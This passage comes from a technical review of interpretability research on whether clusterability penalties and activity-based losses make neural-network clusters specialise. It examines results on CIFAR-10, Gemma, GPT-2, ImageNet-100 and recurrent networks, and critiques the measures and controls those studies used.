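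A cluster includes both input and output neurons of fc2. When no weights cross between clusters and the layer has no biases, setting a cluster's inputs to zero also sets its outputs to zero, so switching off either has the same effect. In the control network, the choice matters. If the experimenter sets only the other groups' outputs to zero, the remaining 16 output neurons still receive all their usual signals. If the other groups' inputs are set to zero as well, those 16 neurons lose three quarters of their input connections. They might then fail on every label just because of the missing signals, which would make the penalized clusters look more capable by comparison.

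Repeating the training from several random starts would also help. If the researchers assign the clusters arbitrarily, there is no reason for trucks to end up in cluster 1 every time. But if the penalty causes specialization, some cluster should become the main one for trucks in most runs, and more often than in control networks.

On 25 July 2025, the team published a comparison with networks trained without the penalty and dropped its original claim. The next day, Golechha withdrew the workshop paper from the public archive arXiv. He wrote in a note that some interpretations of the results "were incorrect" and that further experiments showed the techniques "did not scale well". He referred readers to the revised 2025 paper for the corrected results but did not specify which interpretations were wrong.

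## The July 2025 comparison with networks trained without the penalty

In their July 2025 revision, Golechha and colleagues compared the penalized image classifier with one trained without the penalty and found that the unpenalized network's clusters also specialized by label. They still reported their original finding that the penalty makes circuits smaller.

### Ordinary clusters on CIFAR-10

Golechha and colleagues also trained the CIFAR-10 classifier without the penalty, divided it into arbitrary clusters and ran the tests on those. Individual clusters again mattered more for some labels than for others. This network's training did not involve clusters, so the specialization must come from ordinary training and from where the experimenters divided the layer.

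The earlier measurements may still be correct, and cluster 3 of the penalized network may be necessary and sufficient for "deer". But a researcher could apparently also have found clusters tied to labels by dividing a network trained without the penalty into four blocks.

The comparison also weakens the evidence for themes in the clusters. In February, Golechha and colleagues suggested that one cluster helped with "ship", "airplane" and "bird" because all three have a pointed front, a nose or a beak. If arbitrary blocks of neurons each favour several labels, some of those sets of labels will seem to have a theme by coincidence.

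The penalty may still have a benefit that label plots don't measure. Even if penalized clusters are no more specialized, they are easier to isolate, because an analyst can extract one from fc2 together with its inputs without changing what the cluster computes.

A small effect on specialization also remains possible. Ruling it out would take a numerical score for specialization and many pairs of networks trained from different random starts.

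### Why arbitrary clusters can look specialized

A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than measurements of the CIFAR-10 network, shows how this can happen. Suppose the network needs 2 of the layer's 64 neurons for each label, and the four clusters hold 16 neurons each. Wherever the first neuron falls, 15 of the other 63 are in the same cluster, so the chance that both fall in one cluster is 15/63, or about 24 percent.

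On average, a random division should put both neurons for about 2.4 of the ten labels in a single cluster. That cluster would pass both tests for the label. If the ten pairs of neurons fall independently, about 73 percent of random divisions will put both neurons in a single cluster for at least two labels. The February paper described a cluster as both necessary and sufficient for two labels, "truck" and "deer".

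The result depends heavily on how many neurons each label needs:

| Neurons per label | Chance that one cluster holds them all | Expected labels with a single owner, out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 |
| 2 | 24% | 2.4 |
| 3 | 5.4% | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.1% | 0.1 |

It is more common for a cluster to hold most of a label's neurons than all of them. With four neurons per label, there is an 18 percent chance that some cluster holds at least three, which would make the label seem to belong mostly to that cluster. If a topic instead depends about equally on 100 neurons scattered through a very large layer, each of four clusters would hold about 25 of them, give or take 4, and switching off any cluster would do similar damage.

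Real neurons usually contribute to several labels in varying amounts, so the true figures for fc2 could be quite different. An experimenter could estimate them by silencing the 64 neurons one at a time and recording which labels the network then classifies less accurately.

### Separated weights in Pythia-70m

A penalty is unlikely to make clusters specialize unless it separates them. Golechha and colleagues tested this separation on Pythia-70m with different numbers of clusters. The table gives the clusterability score C before and after two passes of further training with the penalty.

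| Clusters (k) | Score without structure (1/k) | C before | C after | Size of a typical crossing weight, relative to one inside a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.09 |

The last column can be calculated from C after training, if the clusters are equal in size and "typical" means the square root of the average squared weight. C falls slightly as the number of clusters rises because more of the weights then cross between clusters, even though the typical crossing weight gets smaller.

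So the penalty clearly made the networks more clusterable, as intended. But with four clusters, the weights between clusters are still about a ninth as large as those within them, and there are three times as many of them. Béna and Goodman's recurrent networks specialized strongly only when almost no connections crossed between modules, so one could still argue that a C of 0.97 is too low for strong specialization.

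That defence doesn't work for the CIFAR-10 comparison, because Golechha and colleagues reached 0.99 in the workshop version of the experiment on the stricter score that doesn't square the weights.

### Chemistry questions in Gemma

Golechha and colleagues also tested whether clusters specialize by kind of input. They divided Gemma-1B, a Google language model with about a billion parameters, into four clusters. For inputs, they used questions from a public dataset on organic, inorganic and physical chemistry, with topics such as naming compounds, oxidation states and reaction speeds. They grouped the questions by meaning at two levels of detail to look for clusters that mattered more for some groups than for others.

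The clusters hardly specialized, with or without the penalty, and the penalized model performed worse than the control.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, the clusters specialized both with and without the penalty. In both cases, whether clusters looked specialized depended on the network and the task, and the penalty made no clear difference.

Gemma was a harder test for the penalty than the image classifier because it had already learned to answer questions before the penalty was added. Ordinary training had spread its functions across neurons without regard to the clusters imposed later. Dividing the neurons arbitrarily into four clusters means that three quarters of the weights in each penalized matrix connect different clusters, and the penalty shrinks those weights whether or not the model relies on them. This could explain the loss of performance. A language model trained with the penalty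 from the start, as the small image classifier was, might develop a different organization.

### Two readings of the GPT-2 counts

The most promising result for language models in February came from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Each of its 12 layers has an attention part, which passes information between words, and a fully connected part, which processes each word separately. Golechha and colleagues trained the model further on Wikipedia text and applied the penalty, with four clusters, to the input matrices of the fully connected parts. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same text for just as long without the penalty.

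They then took samples that the intact model got right and ran the keep-only test on each cluster. This gives each sample a number N from 1 to 4, where 4 means the sample relied on all four clusters. Low values were more common in the penalized model, and high values in the control. N was 4 for about 30 percent of the control model's samples, compared with about 1 percent of the penalized model's.

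The main text defines N as the number of clusters a sample needs for a correct prediction, but the appendix defines it as the number of clusters that fail on the sample when used alone.

| N | If N counts clusters that the sample needs | If N counts clusters that fail alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One cluster is enough | Three succeed alone, one fails |
| 2 | Two must work together | Two succeed alone, two fail |
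| 3 | Three must work together | One succeeds alone, three fail |
| 4 | All four must work together | None succeeds alone |

Under both definitions, a high N means that a sample depends more on several clusters, and high values were more common in the control model. The definitions differ most when N is 1. If N counts the clusters a sample needs, that one cluster might have specialized in the sample. If N counts the clusters that fail on the sample when used alone, the other three can each handle it, so they are duplicates for that sample.

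The appendix is more likely to describe what the researchers computed, because it lists the steps of the calculation. Those steps are run on one cluster at a time, so they can't show whether a sample that no cluster gets right on its own needs two clusters or all four.

However, Golechha and colleagues also report that for about 80 percent of samples, no single cluster of the penalized model gave the correct label. If this figure comes from the same model and test, it contradicts the appendix, because these samples would have an N of 4 and only about 1 percent of samples did. Under the main text's definition, they would have an N of 2 or more, which is possible if no more than about a fifth of all samples have an N of 1. But the steps in the appendix could not have produced those values.

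The 80 percent finding counts against the idea that each cluster handles its own share of the text, because most predictions needed at least two clusters. The clusters could still perform different steps of the same prediction.

Even samples that need only one cluster would be weak evidence of specialization. When the experimenters switch off three clusters, the attention parts still run, and many next words are easy to guess. To know that a cluster handled a sample, the experimenters would also have to check that the model fails with all four clusters off.

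The counts also don't show what a cluster's samples have in common. The February paper reported that the penalized clusters were "all similarly useful", meaning that each contributed to about the same number of samples. Assigning samples to clusters at random would produce the same balance.

### Smaller circuits

The remaining benefit in the revised paper was smaller circuits. To find the circuit for a label, Golechha and colleagues used an automated method that repeatedly removes connections the network doesn't need to recognize that label. The effective circuit size is the share of the network's parameters that are left. On CIFAR-10, circuits in the control network were 61.25 percent larger on average than those in the penalized network, with differences ranging from 33 to 90 percent across labels. On MNIST, they were about 38 percent larger on average, with a range of 8 to 68 percent.

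The CIFAR-10 figures are given to two decimal places but are less precise than that. The ten differences are all simple fractions, such as 6/7, 5/8 and 5/9, so probably either the sizes were rounded or the method removed connections in large batches. The figures also come unchanged from the withdrawn workshop paper by Golechha and colleagues.

A penalty that drives weights to nearly zero could make circuits smaller simply by leaving fewer usable connections to include, without organizing the computation any better. Golechha and colleagues argue that this can't explain the 61 percent difference in circuit size, because by their count only 1,024 of the network's 271,424 parameters, about 0.4 percent, are connections between clusters.

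This argument doesn't work because it miscounts the crossing weights and compares them with the whole network instead of the circuits. There are 3,072 crossing weights, while the circuits contain less than about 1 percent of the network's parameters, or roughly 2,700. The crossing weights therefore outnumber the parameters in an entire circuit.

For example, suppose that a circuit in the penalized network has 1,400 parameters. A circuit 61.25 percent larger has about 2,260, which is about 860 more. That difference is less than both 3,072 and 1,024, so the missing crossing weights could account for all of it. This would require about half of the control circuit's parameters to be in fc2, because about a quarter of any weights spread evenly over fc2 lie inside clusters and would remain. Counting each circuit's parameters in each layer would show whether that many are in fc2.

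The missing weights can also shrink a circuit indirectly. If a neuron in fc1 no longer influences any neuron that matters for "truck", the circuit for "truck" can drop that neuron's 4,096 incoming weights as well.

Research on sparse language models makes this explanation more plausible. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* compared a sparse model, in which most weights are zero, with a dense model that predicted text equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given performance on the tested tasks. So sparsity can make circuits much smaller even without a penalty on connections between preassigned clusters.

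A better control for the clusterability penalty would be a network with an equally sparse fc2, but with the 1,024 remaining weights placed at random. If that network's circuits were as small as the penalized network's, the clusters would have contributed nothing to the reduction in circuit size.

A circuit can also be small without being specialized. For example, the circuits for "truck" and "deer" can both be small and still use the same neurons. *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks* uses separate measures for how few weights a selected part of the network contains, how well that part preserves the original function and how specialized it is.

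A very small circuit may not distinguish images with its label from other images. If the pruning method checks accuracy only on photographs of trucks, a circuit that outputs "truck" for every image will pass. Testing each circuit on photographs of other things would rule out this possibility.

### The same algorithm for modular addition

Golechha and colleagues trained their small transformer to solve modular addition completely while raising C to nearly 1 in every penalized component. They inferred from its embeddings that it used the same algorithm as an unpenalized transformer.

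Similar embeddings are not enough to establish this. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found two different algorithms that start from the same embeddings. In both, the network represents each number as a point on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. In the "Clock" algorithm, the network adds the two numbers' angles. In the "Pizza" algorithm, it finds the midpoint between the two points and uses the midpoint's direction to work out the sum. The scores they give a possible answer c to the sum a + b are

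$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

Here w is 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and the frequency k is a whole number that sets the order of the numbers around the circle.

Both scores are highest for the correct answer, but the Pizza score also depends on how far apart a and b are. On a clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and has no direction. The extra factor in the Pizza formula is then 0, so every answer gets the same score. Networks compensate for this by using several circles with different frequencies.

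Zhong and colleagues told the algorithms apart by checking how much the score of the correct answer depended on the difference between a and b. On a scale from 0 (the difference matters most) to 1 (it doesn't matter), their Pizza network scored 0.17 and their Clock network 0.85. The same test on the penalized transformer would show whether the penalty had changed one algorithm into the other.

The conclusion may still be right at a more abstract level. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same general procedure but differ in detail. Neurons with the same frequency form a group, each group favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and together the groups single out the correct answer.

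Each cluster could specialize in some of these frequencies. The penalty covers the whole transformer apart from its inputs and outputs. If the clusters line up from one matrix to the next, the network is effectively four narrow networks side by side, each of which receives both numbers and adds its own scores to the total. The narrow networks could divide the frequencies among themselves, or all four could use the same ones.

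An experimenter could distinguish these two cases by finding every neuron's main frequency and checking whether the neurons in a cluster have fewer distinct frequencies than a random group of the same size. Repeating the count in a transformer trained without the penalty would show whether the penalty was responsible.

### Localized features and the size of subtasks

Golechha and colleagues offer two possible explanations for their results. The first is about whether each feature is localized in a few neurons or distributed across many. If a few neurons carry most of the information about each label, an arbitrary division will often put them in the same cluster, as in the calculation with two neurons per label. If many neurons share the information, every cluster will contain some of it.

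This would explain the difference between CIFAR-10 and Gemma. The image classifier has 64 neurons in the penalized layer and only ten labels. Gemma has far more neurons, and a topic such as oxidation states probably draws on many features that other topics also use. Neurons with mixed selectivity would spread these features further. The explanation also fits the control networks, because it depends on how ordinary training arranges features, not on the penalty.

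But localization does not explain why the penalty failed to change that arrangement. The unpenalized layers around fc2 may have let the network satisfy the penalty without gathering a distributed feature in one place.

The second explanation is that the researchers looked for subtasks at the wrong level of detail. A cluster's job could be narrower than a chemistry topic. Reading the numbers in a formula, for example, would help with both oxidation states and reaction speeds. With only four clusters, each would also have to contain many such jobs. Their effects would average out over a whole topic, so the cluster would look general even if no other cluster did any of its jobs. A job could also be broader than a topic, such as keeping track of grammar.

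This explanation is hard to test, because anyone can answer a negative result by proposing a finer or coarser set of subtasks. An experimenter could avoid this problem by deriving the subtasks from the clusters. They would switch off each cluster on half of the questions, describe what the affected questions have in common, and use that description to predict which questions in the other half the network will get wrong without that cluster. The experiment also needs a control network, because the CIFAR-10 comparison showed that arbitrary clusters can have recognizable preferences too.

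## The 2026 re-test on 100-class images and penalties on activity

In August 2026, Rossigneux and Haroun published a re-test of the clusterability penalty, which they used as a baseline for their own method. The July 2025 comparison had relied on plots of accuracy by label. The re-test scores specialization numerically, with and without the penalty, on tasks with 100 classes instead of ten.

Their main dataset was ImageNet-100, photographs from 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They also used CIFAR-100, small photographs in 100 classes. Three convolutional blocks turn each ImageNet photograph into 2,048 numbers. These pass through three fully connected layers of 512 neurons each (fc1, fc2 and fc3) to the 100 outputs. In the main experiment, they divided fc2 into four clusters. If the clusters shared the classes evenly, each would specialize in about 25 of them.

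### Class-cluster mutual information

For each image, Rossigneux and Haroun find the most active cluster. A cluster's activity is the square root of the sum of its neurons' squared activities. They then calculate how much the identity of the most active cluster tells about the image's class:

$$\text{MI} = \sum_{c,k} p(c,k)\,\ln\frac{p(c,k)}{p(c)\,p(k)}$$

Here p(c,k) is the share of all images that belong to class c and activate cluster k most, p(c) is the share that belong to class c, and p(k) is the share that activate cluster k most. The result is in nats, the unit of information for natural logarithms. It is 0 if the proportion of images that activate each cluster most is the same in every class. With four clusters, the maximum is ln 4, or 1.386, which occurs when all images within a class activate the same cluster most and each cluster is most active for a quarter of all images.

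A simple model makes the scores easier to interpret. Suppose that each class has a main cluster, the one that most often comes first on its images, and that each of the four clusters is the main one for equally many classes. Suppose also that the other three clusters come first equally often on the rest of the class's images. Each score then corresponds to a share of images on which the main cluster comes first. That share would be 25 percent by chance.

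| Data | Penalty | Accuracy | Mutual information | Images on which the favourite comes first, in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100 | No | 58.8% | 0.036 ± 0.006 | 37% |
| ImageNet-100 | Yes | 57.7% | 0.049 ± 0.012 | 39% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 47.8% | 0.114 ± 0.049 | 47% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 49.0% | 0.139 ± 0.037 | 50% |

The penalty raised the score slightly on both datasets, but by no more than about the variation between runs. Changing the dataset changed the score more than adding the penalty did. Dividing fc2 into more clusters did not help much either. The penalized networks scored 0.062 with 8 clusters, which is 3 percent of the maximum, and 0.113 with 16, which is 4 percent.

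A May 2026 draft also describes a test on ResNet-18. The ordinary and penalized versions both scored between 0.04 and 0.06, so the weak result is not limited to the small network.

Rossigneux and Haroun don't report the penalty's weight λ or the clusterability score C that their penalized networks reached, so it's unclear whether a stronger penalty would have given a different result.

### Agreement between separate runs

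If the penalty leads networks to sort classes into natural groups, such as animals and vehicles, separately trained networks should find similar groups. Rossigneux and Haroun say a cluster owns a class if it is the most active cluster on more of that class's images than any other cluster. They counted how many of the pairs of classes that shared an owner in a network with four clusters also shared one in another network with eight.

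In the penalized networks, 21.7 percent of the pairs stayed together. Randomly shuffling the assignments, while keeping the number of classes per cluster fixed, gave 23.7 percent, so the two groupings agreed no better than chance. Between 8 and 16 clusters, 11.3 percent of the pairs stayed together, compared with 9.6 percent after shuffling, so those groupings agreed slightly at most.

This is evidence against natural groups, but each network's clusters could still have specialized in their own way. For example, one network might separate animals from vehicles while another separates indoor scenes from outdoor ones.

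The chance level also implies that a few clusters owned most of the classes. If eight clusters each owned 12 or 13 classes, a random pair of classes would share an owner less than 12 percent of the time, but the actual chance level was twice that.

### The switch-off test

Rossigneux and Haroun ran their switch-off test on penalized networks as well as on the ordinary classifier discussed earlier. Layers fc2 and fc3 each had four clusters. The table gives the average accuracy losses in percentage points.

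| Layer | Penalty | Loss on own classes | Loss on other classes | Gap | Classes owned by each cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fc2 | No | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 | 39, 38, 15, 8 |
| fc2 | Yes | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 | 69, 16, 12, 3 |
| fc3 | No | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 | 45, 34, 11, 10 |
| fc3 | Yes | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 | 86, 8, 4, 2 |

By this test, the penalty made the clusters more specialized, with the gap about twice as large as in the control network in both layers. In fc2, the penalized clusters mattered more for their own classes and less for the others, so greater overall damage alone does not explain the larger gap.

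However, the penalized clusters owned very unequal numbers of classes, and one cluster in fc3 owned 86 of the 100. This imbalance can produce a gap without any specialization. Suppose every class loses 20 points when the cluster with 86 classes is switched off, and 5 points when any other cluster is switched off. Each cluster then affects all classes equally, but the large cluster supplies 86 of the 100 losses in the average for own classes and only 14 of the 300 in the average for other classes. The average loss is 17.9 points on own classes and 5.7 on others, a gap of 12 points.

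The results for individual clusters avoid this problem and still favour the penalty. In each layer, every penalized cluster has a larger gap than every control cluster. In fc2, the gaps range from 14.1 to 55.0 points for the four penalized clusters and from 7.3 to 13.7 for the control clusters. In fc3, they range from 16.1 to 37.8 points for the penalized clusters and from 5.0 to 8.9 for the control clusters.

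The largest gaps are probably inflated. A cluster that owns only three classes likely owns the three most closely tied to it, whereas a cluster that owns 25 also owns weaker cases. If the classes' dependence on a cluster follows a bell curve, the gap between the top 3 classes and the rest is about 40 percent larger than the gap between the top 25 and the rest. This effect could account for some of the 55-point gap for a cluster with three classes, but it doesn't explain the 14.1-point gap for the cluster with 69.

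A more serious limitation is that all these figures come from one network trained from a single random start. The spread among that network's four clusters does not measure how much the results would change if the network were trained again.

Even if the penalty reliably widens the gap, specialization this uneven would be of limited use to an analyst, because a cluster responsible for 86 classes is not much easier to understand than the whole layer.

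### Why the two measures disagree

Mutual information hardly changed with the penalty, while the gap in the switch-off test doubled. Different training runs may explain some of this, but the two measures can also give conflicting results for the same network.

One reason is that owning a class requires only a small lead. If cluster D were the most active on 31 percent of the images in every class, and clusters A, B and C on 23 percent each, D would own all 100 classes. The mutual information would still be 0, because knowing which cluster was the most active on an image wouldn't help predict its class. The penalized networks may have been somewhat like this. In the main experiment with four clusters, each cluster was the most active on a similar number of images, even though ownership in the switch-off test was so uneven.

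A cluster's activity also isn't a reliable guide to its influence. The rescaling that Filan and colleagues guarded against can make a cluster twice as active without changing the network's outputs. The cluster might then be the most active on every image, which would reduce the mutual information to 0, but the switch-off test would still give the same losses for each class. Dividing each cluster's activity by its average before choosing the most active one would remove this dependence on scale.

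The measures can also disagree in the opposite direction. If two clusters carry the same information but one responds more strongly to dogs and the other to cars, mutual information will be high, yet switching off either cluster may do no damage.

The switch-off test therefore measures more directly whether clusters do different jobs, but the mutual-information result is better replicated. Together they give weak evidence that the penalty can increase specialization on labels, and no evidence that it does so in a balanced or repeatable way.

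### The cost in accuracy

Rossigneux and Haroun's results show little or no loss of accuracy from enforcing clusterability, although they write that it "damages the accuracy of the task". With the penalty, accuracy fell by 1.1 points on ImageNet-100 and rose by 1.2 points on CIFAR-100, well within the variation between runs. On two other random selections of 100 ImageNet classes, the penalized network was equally accurate on one and 0.2 points better on the other. The largest loss with four clusters was also 1.1 points, on ResNet-18 in the May draft.

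They also say their own method keeps accuracy close to that of an ordinary network, but its accuracy on ImageNet-100 was 57.8 percent, almost the same as with the penalty. Since the two methods are about equally accurate, the argument for theirs depends on specialization.

### Sparse Competitive Modules

Their method, Sparse Competitive Modules, does not penalize any weights. It makes the clusters compete for images.

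For each image, the network first computes every cluster's activity, $E_k$, as in the measure above. It turns these activities into shares that add up to 1:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{E_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{E_j/\tau}}$$

The constant τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the shares favour the most active cluster. The method then adds two terms to the loss, both based on entropy, which is high when the shares are even and low when one cluster dominates:

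$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \alpha\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(q(x_i)) - H(\bar q)\right)$$

B is the number of images in a training batch, $q(x_i)$ holds the shares for image i, $\bar q$ is the average of these shares over the batch, and α is 0.1. The first entropy term rewards the network for concentrating each image's shares in one cluster, and the second rewards it for using all clusters about equally over the batch.

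The method needs both terms so that the loss falls only when one cluster is clearly the most active on each image and that cluster differs between images. Suppose that a batch has four images, and that on each image one cluster has an activity of 5 and the others have activities of 2, 1 and 1. The entropy of each image's shares is then about 0.36. If a different cluster leads on each image and the average shares are even, the entropy of the average shares is 1.386, and the bracket is about −1.03. If each cluster's activity is the same on all four images, both entropies are about 0.36 and the bracket is 0. The bracket is also 0 if all clusters are equally active on every image.

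Finally, the network keeps the output of the most active cluster and sets the others to zero, during both training and use. The classification loss therefore updates only the chosen cluster's part of the layer on each image. A cluster that is chosen for many dog photographs gets better at classifying dogs.

In most experiments, the clusters also competed for neurons. Rossigneux and Haroun placed the neurons on a ring and gave each cluster a zone. The width of each zone could change during training, but the total width was fixed. The zones had soft edges, so a neuron could belong partly to two clusters.

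### How specialized the competing clusters became

With four clusters in fc2, the mutual information on ImageNet-100 was 0.649 nats, compared with 0.049 for the clusterability penalty. In the simple model above, 0.649 nats means that a class's favourite cluster comes first on about 79 percent of its images. The ring accounts for part of the increase. In a separate comparison, the score was 0.638 with the ring and 0.409 with four fixed blocks of equal width. The clusterability penalty also used fixed blocks, so 0.409 is the fairer figure to compare with its 0.049, and it is still more than eight times as high.

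Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, also shared a cluster about three times as often as expected by chance. Separate networks agreed on the groupings more than they had with the penalty. Of the pairs of classes that shared a cluster in a network with four clusters, 28.3 percent also shared one in a network with eight. Chance would give 13.9 percent, and splitting each of the four clusters into two equal halves would give about 48 percent.

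Rossigneux and Haroun compared this with a learned router, a small extra layer that decides which cluster to use. Large language models often use such routers to choose between groups of neurons called experts. The two methods performed similarly with four clusters, but the router did worse with more clusters.

| Clusters | Accuracy, competing clusters | Accuracy, learned router | Mutual information, competing clusters | Mutual information, learned router |
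|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 57.9% | 57.6% | 0.638 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 57.8% | 55.5% | 0.891 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 56.8% | 51.0% | 1.297 | 0.90 |

The router's accuracy fell by more than six points between 4 and 16 clusters. The comparison shows that a network can choose clusters well without a separate router, though a better-tuned router might have done as well.

The results also depended on which layer contained the clusters. In a series of single runs, mutual information with competing clusters was 0.41 in fc1, 0.50 in fc2 and 0.66 in fc3. Accuracy was 1.6 points below the baseline with clusters in fc1 and slightly above it with clusters in fc2 or fc3. Rossigneux and Haroun suggest that early features are still useful for most classes, so restricting each image to one cluster at that stage discards needed information.

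Clusters could work alone only when the network was trained with one active cluster. When Rossigneux and Haroun kept all clusters active during training, with the same entropy terms, the most active cluster still depended on the class. But accuracy fell when they then used only one cluster per image, because the clusters had become dependent on each other. Networks trained with one active cluster also lost accuracy when all clusters were switched on. Accuracy fell from 58.1 to 53.5 percent when only fc2 had competing clusters, and from 59.4 to 36.2 percent when both fc2 and fc3 did.

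### A measure close to the training objective

The comparison by mutual information favours the competing clusters from the start. The bracket in their loss is the negative of the mutual information between the image and the chosen cluster, if one treats the shares as probabilities. Training therefore maximizes

$$I(\text{image};\text{cluster}) = I(\text{class};\text{cluster}) + I(\text{image};\text{cluster}\mid\text{class})$$

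The first term on the right is class-cluster mutual information, which Rossigneux and Haroun use to score the result, except that their score counts only the most active cluster. The second term is information about differences between images of the same class. A method that maximizes the sum is likely to do better on the first term than one that ignores activity.

The entropy terms did not guarantee a high score, though, because they use no labels. The network could have satisfied them by sending bright photographs to one cluster and dark ones to another, and the clusters would then have depended little on class. The extent to which the clusters followed classes and broad categories is therefore a real finding. That connection came from training the network to classify images at the same time.

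The switch-off test is less closely related to the objective, and its results are less favourable to competing clusters. With competing clusters, the gap between own and other classes in fc2 was 11.0 points, about the same as in the control network (10.6) and half as large as with the clusterability penalty (21.9). In fc3, the gap was 18.2 points, the largest of the three networks. Each cluster owned 23 to 28 classes, a much more even split than with the penalty. These figures also come from one random start.

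The competing clusters may also be partly interchangeable. In these networks, accuracy was about 59 percent with one active cluster per layer. Switching off a cluster in fc2 lowered accuracy on its own classes by 22 points, which leaves about 37 percent if the test also used one active cluster per layer. By the simple model, each class's favourite cluster handled around 78 percent of that class's images. If the network had failed on all of those images, accuracy could not have been above 22 percent, so other clusters must then have classified many of them correctly.

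### Minimizing mutual information between two groups

Another activity-based penalty reduces the information that clusters share. Researchers tested it in 2025 on recurrent networks, including the one mentioned earlier with two independent memory channels. They divided the recurrent neurons into two equal groups and penalized the mutual information between the groups' activities. Mutual information is hard to calculate directly, so they trained a second network to estimate it. They alternated between training this network to improve its estimate and training the recurrent network to perform its task while lowering the estimate.

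In the memory task, brief pulses switched two bits on or off, and the network had to remember both states until the next pulse. It had 40 recurrent neurons and one output per bit. The researchers did not assign either group to a bit.

All 20 networks trained with the penalty and all 20 trained without it learned the task. To measure specialization, the researchers compared how strongly each group's activity correlated with each output, on a scale from 0 (no difference between the groups) to 1 (complete separation). The average was 0.62 ± 0.32 with the penalty and 0.07 ± 0.06 without it. In the penalized networks, one group usually tracked the first bit and the other tracked the second, while neurons in the unpenalized networks mostly responded to both.

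The variation is large partly because a network can satisfy the penalty without dividing the task between groups. In 10 of the 20 runs, the recurrent connections did not form two clear groups. In one such run that the researchers examined, one group did almost the whole task and the other group's activity was mostly noise, so the two groups shared little information. The entropy term for balanced use prevents a similar collapse in Sparse Competitive Modules.

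In the second task, the network received the sum of two chaotic signals, each with three components, and had to recover both. Unlike in the memory task, the signals did not have separate inputs. The 100 recurrent neurons again formed two groups. The researchers measured output separation, which is 1 if each group connects only to the output for one signal and 0 if both groups connect equally to both. Output separation was 0.173 ± 0.151 with the penalty and 0.021 ± 0.015 without it.

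The difference was statistically clear, but the separation was far from complete. The groups' activity was more specialized than their output weights, with a correlation score of 0.49 ± 0.29 on a similar scale. These results measure only correlation and wiring, so they do not show that switching off one group would spare the other signal.

The wiring between recurrent neurons separated even less, with a Q score of 0.088 in the signal task and 0.114 in the memory task. For two equal groups, these scores mean that roughly 60 percent of the connection weight was inside the groups, compared with 50 percent by chance. In the memory task, activity separated earlier in training than the wiring did. In the signal task, when the researchers removed an L2 penalty on the weights, Q dropped to 0.013, but the correlation score was still 0.46.

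Groups can therefore specialize while remaining closely connected. A clusterability penalty can produce the reverse, groups that are weakly connected but not specialized. This result fits the distinction in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* between structural modularity, which concerns wiring, and functional modularity, which concerns what the parts do.

### Penalties that combine weights and activity

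A penalty can also depend on both wiring and activity. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks with four inputs and four outputs. Each output was a different nonlinear function of one input, so the ideal network consists of four separate paths.

They first added random noise to the neurons. Noise of constant size did not produce separate paths, but noise that grew with a neuron's activity did. They then worked out how much error the noise adds on average in a network with one hidden layer:

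$$\Delta L = \sigma^2 \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\,|h_j|^{a}$$

Here $h_j$ is the activity of hidden neuron j, $W_{ij}$ is its weight to output i, σ sets the strength of the noise, and a sets how fast the noise grows with activity. If a is 0, activity drops out and the formula becomes an L2 penalty on the weights. That penalty is the same whether each neuron carries one signal or a mixture, as in the earlier two-variable example, so it does not favor separating them. If a is 1 or 2, strong weights increase the penalty mainly on active neurons. Using this formula as a penalty, without any noise, also produced separate paths.

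The paths did not appear in a linear network, even with noise that grew with activity. They also required exponentially more training examples as the number of separate parts in the task increased. The task was as favourable as possible, because no output needed more than one input.

Penalties on weights alone can also encourage specialization under some conditions. In *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, networks learned five calculation rules at once, with a separate output for each. An L1 penalty concentrated the effects of the important weights on fewer rules. In the last hidden layer, the median score for this concentration rose from 0.28 without the penalty to 0.88 with a moderately strong one. The first hidden layer changed much less. An L2 penalty was less effective than L1.

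This network had no preassigned clusters, and its separate outputs indicated which computations belonged together. A weight used only for rule 1 can remain at the end of the network because its output matters only for rule 1. Clusters in a single penalized middle layer have no such link to particular outputs.

### What activity-based losses reward

The three networks from the beginning of this report, which have the same clusterability score, show how activity changes the objective. The clusters in the split network divide the classes between them, those in the duplicate network carry the same evidence, and those in the two-bit network supply one bit each. The table gives the information measures for each network in nats.

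| Network | Clusterability score C | Information about the class from the more active cluster | Information shared by the two clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Duplicate | 1 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Two-bit | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Rewarding input-dependent competition favours the split network, because different classes activate different clusters. In the other two networks, both clusters are always equally active. Minimizing shared information favours the two-bit network, because its clusters are independent. It penalizes the split network, because one cluster being inactive implies that the other is active.

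A loss on activity can therefore rule out duplicate clusters, which a penalty on weights can't do. But it also determines which kind of specialization the network is likely to develop. Making clusters compete for images suits specialization on labels or kinds of input, while minimizing the information clusters share suits independent subtasks. If a task's parts are unknown, a researcher has to choose an objective before knowing which one fits.

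## Specialization in networks trained without any penalty, 2021 to 2026

The July 2025 comparison found specialization in one small image classifier trained without a penalty. Studies of other networks trained without one show how much specialization to expect and where in a network to look for it.

### Learned weight masks

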